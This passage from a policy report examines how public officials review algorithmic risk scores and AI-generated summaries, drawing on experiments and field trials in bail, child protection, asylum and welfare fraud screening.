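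An official can reasonably trust advice more when it matches their own judgement. In the earlier example, the official is right 70% of the time and the system 80%, so both are right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%. When they agree, they are right about 90% of the time. When they disagree, the system is right only 63% of the time, so the official should trust it less but still follow it. Whether the Dutch officers were wrong to stick to their own view depends on how accurate they and the system were, and a mock system has no track record. The study also did not include a human adviser for comparison, and the officers might have treated a colleague's suggestion the same way.

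### Following advice more readily for some people

Selective adherence can lead to discriminatory outcomes even when a model's errors fall equally on different groups. Suppose the city's 1,400 wrong flags are split evenly between two ethnic groups, 700 in each, and officials dismiss 60% of the wrong flags in the first group and 40% in the second. They dismiss half of the wrong flags overall, but 420 people in the second group still face an investigation, compared with 280 in the first.

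To test for selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the surname of the teacher with the lowest score in their second and third experiments. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and others saw El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent. In the second experiment, 12.3% of them followed the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan surname, and 8.6% did when the teacher had the Dutch one.

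This evidence is weaker than people often assume. The odds ratio was 1.50, with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 2.40. The result is statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, but not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). The researchers registered their prediction in advance, which makes the one-sided test defensible, but a single borderline result needs to be replicated.

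The results did not support their other suspicion, that an algorithm would make the problem worse by giving people an apparently objective reason to act on a prejudice. When the scores came from consultants, participants followed the low score for 12.9% of the Moroccan-Dutch teachers and 6.2% of the Dutch ones. When the scores came from an algorithm, they did so for 11.6% and 10.6%. The gap was smaller with the algorithm, though that difference could be due to chance.

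Among the civil servants the pattern reversed. They followed the low score for 5.0% of Moroccan-Dutch teachers and 8.3% of Dutch ones, a difference that was significant on the two-sided test. The researchers think the benefits affair had made officials more alert to discrimination. They also suggest that civil servants answering a survey on a government-linked panel may have given the answer they thought acceptable. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and neither guarantees that the same officials would be as careful when working through real files a year later.

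### Professionals with a fair and an unfair AI

In a much larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The participants chose between applicants for a living, though in private business, not government. In the experiment, each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well, so they had a reason to take good advice.

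One group had no AI. A second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. The advice still affected their choices. Without an AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the bias by nationality. With the discriminatory AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

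EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, since a biased AI changed who got the job or loan even though participants were warned and free to choose. It provides less support for the idea that professionals use AI selectively to act on their prejudices. Gaudeul and colleagues write that participants overrode the fair AI to favour people they preferred. That can be true, but participants' stated preferences for certain kinds of applicant influenced their choices no more with an AI than without one.

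In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override the AI. A benefits official whose managers expect savings might feel much the same.

### Courts and child protection

American research suggests that people sometimes apply the same risk score differently depending on a defendant's race. Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would reoffend. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants followed the algorithm more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. Like the flight experiments, this research compared algorithmic advice with no advice, so it does not show whether a human expert's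 prediction would have had the same effect.

Under Kentucky's 2011 law, judges could override the default of release without money bail. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright identified two reasons why racial gaps in bail grew after the reform. Judges in counties with a larger white population followed the new default more often, and individual judges were more likely to override it for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. The first reason could widen the gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. The second looks like selective adherence, although judges also see things in court that the data leave out.

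Officials can use a score unequally for reasons other than stereotyping. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia. Judges responded to the risk scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they were systematically lenient towards young defendants, whose age raised their scores. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less blameworthy. An assessor who saw only that judges overrode high scores more often for 19-year-olds might call this bias, even though the judges were applying a principle that the score did not account for.

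Officials can also reduce racial disparities that an algorithm would produce on its own. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) examined four years of decisions by child-protection hotline screeners in Allegheny County. If the county had acted on the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20%. The screeners reduced it to 9%. In interviews, they said they considered a family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations.

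The 20% figure is hypothetical, because the county never let the algorithm decide alone. A smaller gap also does not prove that screeners chose the right children, since some of those they left out may have needed help. But the result is hard to square with the claim that officials generally add their own prejudice to a model's. Kentucky's judges had much less time for each defendant than the screeners had for each report, which may partly explain the difference.

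### Advice from language models

Most of these experiments gave participants a number or a short recommendation. A language model can also write a fluent argument for its answer, so an official who wants to check the answer has to check the reasons too. The argument could expose a mistake or make it more convincing.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested language-model help with a task much like an official's, choosing which legal provision a piece of illegal online content violates. The AI sometimes picked the wrong provision. In near-miss cases, people who received "evaluative" help, meant to help them weigh the options themselves, were 28 percentage points more likely to choose correctly than people who received a conventional explanation of the AI's answer. The rate of automation bias therefore depends heavily on how the model presents its advice, so an agency cannot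 apply a single rate for language models to its own staff.

A comparison with human advice is just as necessary here, since people can also argue persuasively for a wrong answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which American adults consulted either an AI or a human adviser. In practice rounds beforehand, the adviser had argued for the correct answer either every time or only half the time. This design could be adapted for caseworkers, who have their own knowledge of the rules and might be harder to persuade than members of the public.

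### Surveys and real caseloads

Survey experiments are the best available way to test whether people defer to a machine because it is a machine, since researchers can give two groups the same wrong advice and change only its source. But participants on the imaginary school board made only one decision, with the contrary evidence in front of them and nobody's job at stake. The police officers judged at most three cases, and the cadets judged ten. The students in the flight simulator handled 100 events while steering, with an aid that was nearly always right, and they made by far the most errors.

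An official's job has more in common with the simulator. The work is repetitive, other tasks compete for attention, and officials have little reason to check the next file when the tool has been right all morning. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials may become more deferential as they gain experience with systems that perform well, though their own participants had no such experience with the imaginary score.

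Studies of real caseloads avoid these problems but have others. Researchers cannot tell from a high rate of agreement why officials agreed with the algorithm, and they rarely know what the same official would have done if the advice had come from a colleague. They also seldom know the correct decision, which is why the fault in Allegheny's screening tool was so informative.

Officials mostly use contrary evidence when they can see it, and the experiments give little support to the common view that they believe a computer over a human expert. Errors more likely get through because officials do not look for contrary evidence, particularly when a system raises no alarm. The flight experiments show this convincingly for students, and pilots made the same kinds of error, but the experiments with civil servants, police officers and cadets did not test it.

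Selective adherence is a risk, but its size and even its direction vary. Judges in Kentucky widened a racial gap, while screeners in Allegheny narrowed one, so an agency cannot assume its own staff will do either. It has to compare how often staff dismiss wrong flags and how often they dismiss correct ones for each group.

An agency could also test for automation bias in the strict sense during ordinary work. It could give officials the same planted errors, labelled as the system's flags for some and as a colleague's referrals for others, and leave the contrary evidence in the file for them to find. If officials missed the errors equally often in both cases, warning them about computers would probably not help much.

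## How workload, screen design and incentives shape the review

Officials mostly use contrary evidence when they can see it, so an assessor needs to find out what stops them from looking. The obstacle may be a queue that leaves four minutes per file, a screen that puts the payslips three menus deep, or a manager who questions every dismissed flag. An agency can change any of these without changing the model. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) observe in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that audits usually focus on the algorithm's technical performance and neglect how people interact with it.

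### How to study the work

An assessor can start by sitting beside several officials and recording what is on the screen at each step, what the official can open, what each button does and who handles the case next. The record should include people who act before the official does. For example, the UK Home Office, the interior ministry, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), in which managers can narrow the pool of cases. Watching a caseworker would not reveal which cases a manager had already filtered out.

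The assessor should then time real cases, preferably from system logs rather than with a stopwatch, because people slow down when somebody is watching. The average can mislead, because an office that averages 12 minutes per file may spend 22 minutes on half its files and two minutes on the rest. The assessor should compare these times with how long it takes to read the documents, and look separately at busy periods such as the end of the month.

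The assessor then reads the manuals, training slides and performance targets, including any kept in a team leader's private spreadsheet. Interviews help to show whether staff follow them, and managers should not be in the room. The assessor will learn more from "Tell me about the last flag you dismissed" than from "Do you feel free to disagree?" But officials may not know how much a score influenced them, and their memories can be as unreliable as those of the airline pilots in Mosier's study.

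Finally, the assessor reads a random sample of finished files. Signs of independent reasoning include a fact that was not among the model's inputs, a request for a missing document, and an attempt to explain why two records conflict. If none of 100 sampled files contains such a sign, the share of files with one across the office is probably below 3%. Officials may never have been asked to give reasons on the form, so the assessor should also ask a few of them how they reached their decisions.

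### Time per case

Reading the score takes a second and reading the payslips takes much longer, so an official who is short of time skips the payslips first. Ben Green, who studies human oversight of algorithms, gave the example of people who review the account bans that Gmail's spam protection imposes. He notes in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that they "are on a tight schedule".

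That is an expert's observation, and it doesn't measure how many errors an extra five minutes would prevent. Comparing Kentucky's judges with Allegheny County's screeners doesn't measure this either, because the two groups differed in much more than time. An agency could find out by planting errors in its files, giving officials more time on a random half, and comparing how many errors they catch in each half.

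### Judging before or after seeing the score

Agencies usually show officials the score first and ask them to confirm or change it. The score can then act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Agudo and colleagues tested whether it helps to ask people for their own judgement first.

In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three criminal cases with seven witness statements. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case it always contradicted the witnesses. Half the participants saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own verdict with the rating off the screen. The other half gave their verdict first and saw the rating afterwards. Everyone could choose high, medium or low.

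In the case with the wrong rating, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the rating gave the right verdict, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. Many in the first group then abandoned the right verdict when they saw the rating and could confirm or change their answer, which left only 43.2% correct. That was not significantly different from the other group's 34.2% at the same step.

Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong rating, while 67 settled on "medium". A benefits official who must either stop a payment or continue it has no such middle option, so it is hard to say how these people would have decided in a real office.

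The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer witness statements. People who had not yet seen the wrong rating again judged better. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, they put guilt at 18 out of 100, compared with 28 among those who had seen it. With the rating on the screen, only about 30% of each group got all three misleading cases right.

Other experiments give more support to judging first. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made a prediction, saw the algorithm's and then revised their own were the most accurate. In another, by Buçinca and colleagues, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish, and those who answered before seeing wrong advice made fewer mistakes.

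These participants were all doing an unfamiliar task for a researcher. An official who has to write down a view and defend it to a colleague might stick to it more often, or might learn to type a quick guess to get to the score. Either way, the first judgement is useful to an assessor because it shows how often, and in which direction, officials change their minds after seeing the score.

Britain's benefits department avoids the problem by never showing officials the score from its advances model. Wrong scores therefore can't mislead officials, but they also lose any help that correct scores would give. In the first Spanish experiment, 63.2% of people who had seen correct ratings got both of the other cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who had not. The second experiment found no such advantage.

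### Colours and defaults

A traffic-light display puts a claimant who scores 69 in amber and one who scores 71 in red, although their scores are almost the same. The official sees the colour before reading the file. A default makes one outcome happen unless somebody acts, and an official with no strong view, or no time to form one, will tend to leave that outcome in place.

Field evidence on defaults is mixed. Spanish police nearly always kept the risk level VioGén assigned, while Kentucky judges followed the new bail default less over time. The argument against colour coding rests mainly on how colours are thought to influence officials. An agency could test that influence cheaply by showing some officials the colour and others the plain score with its error rate.

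### IPIC and the cost of saying no

IPIC applies rules to immigration records and recommends which case a caseworker should consider next, and for what action. The caseworker accepts or rejects the recommendation. According to training manuals described in a Guardian report, republished by Asian Lite (2024), caseworkers have to explain a rejection. To accept, they click one button and confirm that they have updated the case on other systems. The Home Office declined to comment on whether this difference favours acceptance.

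Writing an explanation takes a caseworker a few minutes, exposes them to criticism and creates a record that a manager can query. Accepting a recommendation without one avoids all this, but leaves an assessor with no reasoning to read. Privacy International, a campaign group, reports that lawyers who went through their clients' files found recommendations that caseworkers had accepted without giving reasons. The form does not ask for reasons in these cases, so their absence does not prove that the caseworkers had failed to think.

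The government's reply is in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), which settled a dispute over documents about the tool. The Home Office told the regulator that IPIC only makes recommendations, involves no profiling and does not advise on whether to grant an application or bail. It said it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It added that accepting a recommendation has no effect until the caseworker enters the action in the main casework system.

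The absence of targets matters, and an assessor should confirm it with team leaders. The extra entry is a weaker safeguard, since a caseworker can type it in without considering the case. The Home Office also checks a random sample of data from its rules every year, but by its own description these checks cover the data and rules, not how caseworkers respond to them.

The regulator accepted the Home Office's account after reading the unredacted guides, and let it withhold the rest. The regulator was ruling on freedom of information and did not observe anyone using the tool. In August 2025 Privacy International asked the same regulator to examine IPIC and a second tool, for reviewing electronic monitoring, under data protection law. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges unclear guidance and "design nudges" that encourage caseworkers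 to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It listed no outcome as of May 2026. Privacy International published redacted caseworker and manager manuals with its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, so outsiders can check some of the instructions that both sides rely on.

Requiring officials to explain why they reject an algorithm's output discourages arbitrary decisions and helps developers find the rules that go wrong. Such extra steps don't always prevent overrides. Allegheny's screeners departed from wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval. In Catalonia, where a second person must validate any change to RisCanvi's rating of a prisoner, staff rarely depart from the tool's output. Agudo and colleagues cite a finding that only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend, but staff do not see this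 figure on the screen. However, the override rate also covers prisoners with low ratings, and nobody has shown that the extra validation keeps it down.

The obvious remedy is to make accepting the model's recommendation take as much effort as overriding it, for example by having the official write one line in either case on what evidence they checked. If that takes too long, the system could prompt for reasons in a random tenth of all cases.

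### Blame and targets

An official who follows a wrong flag can blame the system, but one who dismisses a correct flag has to explain the decision alone. Suppose a city official expects five times as much trouble for dismissing a correct flag as for confirming a wrong one. If *p* is the chance that the flag is correct, the expected trouble is 5*p* for dismissing it and 1 − *p* for confirming it. Confirming is therefore safer for the official whenever *p* is above one in six. The city's flags are correct 30% of the time, so an official who wanted to stay out of trouble would confirm a typical flag even while believing it was probably wrong.

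Australia's health department planned to raise improper overrides of its aged-care tool with the organisations that employed the assessors, which gave those organisations a reason to discourage overrides. Recruiters and bankers interviewed for the European Commission's experiment were reluctant to challenge company guidelines. Removing accountability would not help, because pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more often. Managers could instead review how officials reached a sample of decisions, including those that confirmed the tool's result, without judging how each decision turned out.

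Output targets can have the same effect even if nobody counts overrides. Say the city expects 20 files in a seven-hour day. Confirming a flag takes five minutes, and dismissing one takes 35, because the official has to phone the employer and write up the reasons. Confirming all 20 flags would take 100 minutes, and each one dismissed instead adds 30, so the official can dismiss at most ten in the 420-minute day. On an average day 14 of the 20 flags are wrong, so the official has to confirm at least four wrong flags to meet the target.

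### Training, explanations and loss of skill

In the flight simulator, training helped students resist wrong instructions but not spot the events that the monitor missed. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, found in three medical experiments that warning people about an AI's errors reduced its influence on their decisions. An agency can go beyond a general warning by having officials practise on mistakes its own system has made, such as counting wages twice. This is a reasonable extension of the findings, but results from people warned about an unfamiliar medical AI may not apply to a caseworker who has used the same software for years.

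Explanations have a more limited use. If a screen shows that undeclared earnings drove the score, the official knows which document to check, but the explanation will not reveal evidence that the model never received. The results from the Dutch police officers and from the experiment on illegal online content are not encouraging either.

Some prompts are easier to ignore than others. Students could ignore the on-screen reminder in the flight simulator, which may be why it failed. Making people answer before they see the AI's suggestion, as Buçinca and colleagues did, forces them to do some of the thinking. A benefits office could keep the "confirm" button inactive until the official has opened the payslips, although the official could still open them without reading them.

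Officials who only check a machine's work may lose the ability to do it themselves, and new recruits may never acquire it. This is plausible, but it would happen too slowly for short experiments to detect. If every official decided some cases without the system, they would stay in practice, and the agency could see whether their unaided decisions were getting worse.

### When a language model writes the summary

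An official can compare a score with the file, but a summary is harder to check because it partly replaces the file. The official may notice an invented fact because it conflicts with something else, but nothing on the screen looks wrong when a fact is missing. Suppose an asylum seeker said that the police came for her twice, the second time after she had moved to another city, and the summary mentions only one visit. An official who relied on it might conclude that she could live safely elsewhere in her country.

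The Home Office uses two such tools in asylum work. One searches and summarises information about countries, and the other summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that, in pilots in 2024, caseworkers with interview summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group. That implies about 49 minutes instead of 72, so they evidently still spent time on the transcript. The figures came from the caseworkers' own logs.

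Specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Later checks found decisions of similar quality in both groups. This is reassuring about accurate summaries, but the pilot could not show what happens when a caseworker receives a bad one, because the specialists had removed those they recognised. The Home Office also reports that no interviewee felt a summary had influenced their decision, but interviewees could not report the effect of a missing fact if they never saw it. Of the 26 users who replied to the survey, about six (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

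The summaries had no references showing where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left them out to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said this reduced the time they saved. The country tool gave references, and it saved an average of 37 minutes per case even though caseworkers had to open the full policy document before relying on it.

The interview tool went to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on ministers' answers and freedom of information responses, found that experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed. If the sample was random, chance would not explain the rise from 9% in the pilot. However, the Home Office may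 have applied a stricter standard than in the pilot, and it has not published its marking form.

Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but nobody tells them about the summary or shows it to them. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that omissions may affect cases in ways that are "neither transparent nor predictable". A legal opinion that the group commissioned, reported by the immigration law site EIN, stressed that both tools create new text instead of indexing the source. It also concluded that the Home Office was probably acting unlawfully by not following the government's own guidance on AI.

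Ministers reply that the tool cannot decide a claim, and one of them, Alex Norris, calls it an aid to casework in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). This answers a charge of full automation, but an aid can still change a decision if it omits a fact that would have supported the claim. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). In October 2026 the borders inspector was gathering information about the tools while planning the next year's inspections, but would not confirm whether the inspections would cover them. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit.

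An auditor could have specialists who haven't seen the summaries list the facts that matter in 100 transcripts, then count how many each summary leaves out. The auditor should break down the results by nationality and interview language, since interpreted answers may be harder to summarise.

### What to measure, and which remedies have evidence

An assessor can record the following in almost any office:

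- the median time per file, and the share of files that officials close faster than anyone could read the documents;
- how often officials open the underlying evidence before they decide;
- the clicks, minutes and approvals needed to accept an output and to reject it;
- the share of confirmed cases with a reason that does not simply repeat the output;
- the share of planted errors that officials catch, by type of error and by group of claimants;
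- what managers did after each of the last 20 overrides;
- the share of summaries that omit an important fact.

The evidence for the remedies is uneven, and most of it comes from people who were not public officials.

| Remedy | Support |
|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the output | Better first judgements in several experiments; mixed results for final decisions |
| Teach or warn people about errors | Less influence from wrong advice in experiments; no improvement on missed events in the flight simulator |
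| Make people think before they see the advice | Fewer mistakes in the food experiment; a mere reminder did not help in the simulator |
| Explain the output | No effect on police officers' trust; help in weighing the options worked better in another study |
| Allow more time, drop colours, require equal effort to accept and reject, change targets, review reasoning instead of outcomes, practise without the system, add source references | Recommended because of how the problem arises, without a direct trial in a public office |

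An agency that wants to try something from the last row could first introduce it for a randomly chosen half of its officials and compare how many planted errors each half catches.

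## Comparing the model, the official and the two together

A person wrongly told to repay a benefit is harmed by the final decision, whether the mistake came from the model or the official. An assessor should therefore compare three ways of reaching that decision: the official alone, the model alone, and the official using the model. Even a mediocre model may improve on what the agency did before, and an accurate one may make experienced staff less careful.

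Take the city whose model flags 2,000 benefit recipients, 1,400 of them wrongly. Suppose that, among the files they open, officials wrongly demand money from 40% of the people the city paid correctly and overlook 10% of real overpayments. Without the model, they would pick 2,000 files at random.

| | Paid correctly but selected | Wrongly told to repay | Overpayments found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 1,900 | 760 | 90 |
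| Model alone | 1,400 | 1,400 | 600 |
| Officials using the model | 1,400 | 560 | 540 |

Here the combination wrongs the fewest people and finds almost as many overpayments as the model alone. But the table assumes that officials read a flagged file as critically as a random one. If the flag swayed them into confirming 60% of the wrong flags, 840 people would have to repay money they did not owe, more than if the city had no model.

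### How random assignment helps

Real agencies rarely have all these numbers because of the selective labels problem. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, for example, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to avoid much of this problem by giving officials the model's advice in randomly chosen cases. For example, a court with 2,000 defendants could show the judge a risk score for a randomly chosen half of them.

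| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, then reoffended | 140 | 110 |
| Released without bail, did not reoffend | 560 | 540 |
| Had to pay bail | 300 | 350 |

With the score, the judge releases 30 fewer people who go on to reoffend, but also 20 fewer who do not. Because the court split the defendants at random, each half should contain about the same number of people who would not reoffend if released. The 20 must therefore be among those who had to pay bail, so the score led to 20 more unnecessary bail orders. The judge makes ten fewer mistakes overall, although nobody knows how many of the 300 bail orders without the score, or the 350 with it, were unnecessary. The score does more harm than good if an unnecessary bail order is more than one and a half times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends.

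The method works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. A defendant who heard about a high score might behave differently, which would distort the comparison.

The model alone is harder to evaluate, because judges make the final decisions in such trials. If a judge orders bail for someone the model would release, researchers can't observe what would have happened without bail, as they can when the judge and the model both favour release. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst results the model could have had in the cases where the outcome is unknown. The range between them tends to be narrower when the judge and the model agree more often.

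### Bail in Dane County

The method comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, the officials who hold first hearings after an arrest received a risk assessment in a randomly chosen half of cases. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine factors, including age and criminal history, to score the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A formula then combines the scores with local policy and recommends either cash bail or release without payment. The officials do not have to follow the recommendation.

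Kosuke Imai and colleagues published a first analysis in 2023. Ben-Michael and colleagues then used a slightly updated version of the same interim data, covering 1,891 cases, or about 40% of those in the trial. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge had seen it and in 69.9% when the judge had not, so seeing it raised agreement by only about six percentage points. Without the 69.9% baseline, the 75.5% agreement could look like deference. Agencies that report how often officials agree with a model seldom have such a baseline.

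The advice did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary bail, particularly on non-white defendants. For missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly preferable to the tool alone if an unnecessary bail order is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. For violent crime, that threshold was only 0.35. Below these thresholds, the data did not clearly show that either was better.

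Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to decide. Like the tool, it would have ordered unnecessary bail more often than the judge. This is weak evidence about current models because they are far more capable, but they would have the same problem if they were given only a dozen facts about a defendant.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) is the trial's final report and covers the full period. According to its summary, the tool changed decisions modestly. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, the share released without bail fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of defendants committed a new crime when the tool was available and 27% when it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool also made no significant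 difference to missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants very well, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If the second explanation is right, even a perfect risk score could have prevented little crime, because the bail decisions it was meant to improve had little effect on crime. An assessor comparing the model with the official would miss this unless they also measured what happened to defendants afterwards.

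The county expanded its use of the assessment before these results were available. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that officials would receive the assessment in every eligible case from January 2020, four years before the final report.

### Child protection in Colorado

A trial in a large Colorado county had a more encouraging result. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied teams of about five social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county randomly assigned households to two groups, and from November 2020 to March 2022 the teams could see risk scores for households in only one group. The trial involved 4,681 children and about 170 workers, whereas the first Dane County analysis evaluated a single judge.

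The score, from 1 to 20, resembles the one in Allegheny County and predicts whether the authorities will place the child in foster care within two years. It is based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and does not factor in the new allegation. A family with a long history could therefore get a high score after a trivial report, while a first report of sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate, might get a low one. The workers knew this and did not have to use the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of cases.

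Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as those for injuries and drug exposure, into one index. Children whose teams had the score did 0.05 standard deviations better on this index (p = 0.046). Their injury-related admissions fell by 21%, from 0.17 per child to about 0.13, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068).

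The workers achieved this by choosing different reports to investigate, not by investigating more families or more children with high scores. They still investigated about 30% of reports. Investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the group without the score. In their notes, the team mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together the family's history and left them more time to consider the new allegation in light of that history. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in their notes.

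This is some of the best evidence that officials and a model can work well together, but it is not conclusive. The researchers specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, and the weakest had a p-value of 0.100. The study is also part of a research programme that the tool's main developer co-leads, so an independent replication would be valuable.

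Grimon and Mills found signs that the score reduced racial disparities too. Among children with below-average scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children when the score wasn't used, and the gap largely disappeared when it was. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had little more than 20 children. The tool also appeared to narrow gaps in children's health, but those changes were not statistically significant.

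The county could not legally let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated this by assuming that it would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. They also assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children investigated by the workers but not by the algorithm would have come to no additional harm. Workers with the score still did slightly better than the simulated algorithm, but the difference was not significant. The trial therefore provides stronger evidence that the tool helped the workers than that adding workers improved on the algorithm alone. The algorithm alone would have investigated Hispanic and low-income children more often than the workers did, which is a reason to keep the workers on grounds of equal treatment.

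### When combinations work

Dane County and Colorado are only two places, but *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. Participants included doctors, students and online workers, and tasks ranged from diagnosing disease to spotting fake hotel reviews.

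On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If the law requires an official to decide, the agency can only choose whether to give the official the tool, and the gain over people alone is encouraging. If the agency could also automate the decision, the second result suggests that adding an official may reduce accuracy.

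The average conceals a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and equally accurate AI for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
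| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who are little better than chance at spotting fake reviews have no sound basis for overruling the AI. This fits the Colorado trial, where workers knew about the allegation, which the algorithm did not use. It fits Dane County less well, since the judge was better than the tool at avoiding unnecessary bail but did not improve with its advice.

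Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence in its answer made no significant difference on average. Few experiments divided the work so that the person and the AI each did the part they were better at. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision, as in most public offices.

Results varied widely between experiments, so an agency should not expect its own to match the average. AI has also improved a lot since 2023 and probably now outperforms people at more tasks. That may not be true of a fraud model, whose accuracy is limited by the information in the agency's records. The pooled experiments measured performance on set tasks, so they could not show whether a claimant got a fair hearing.

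### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to compare a model for screening welfare applications with its own caseworkers before adopting it. A caseworker checks each application for irregularities and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and treat groups more equally than caseworkers did. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

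Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how carefully the city developed Smart Check. The system used a type of model whose workings people can follow, with 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefit claims. The designers left out nationality, sex and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. The city carried out several impact assessments, including an IAMA, and consulted outside experts. It also consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which persuaded the city to use fewer inputs. But the council opposed the project itself, arguing in March 2022 that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

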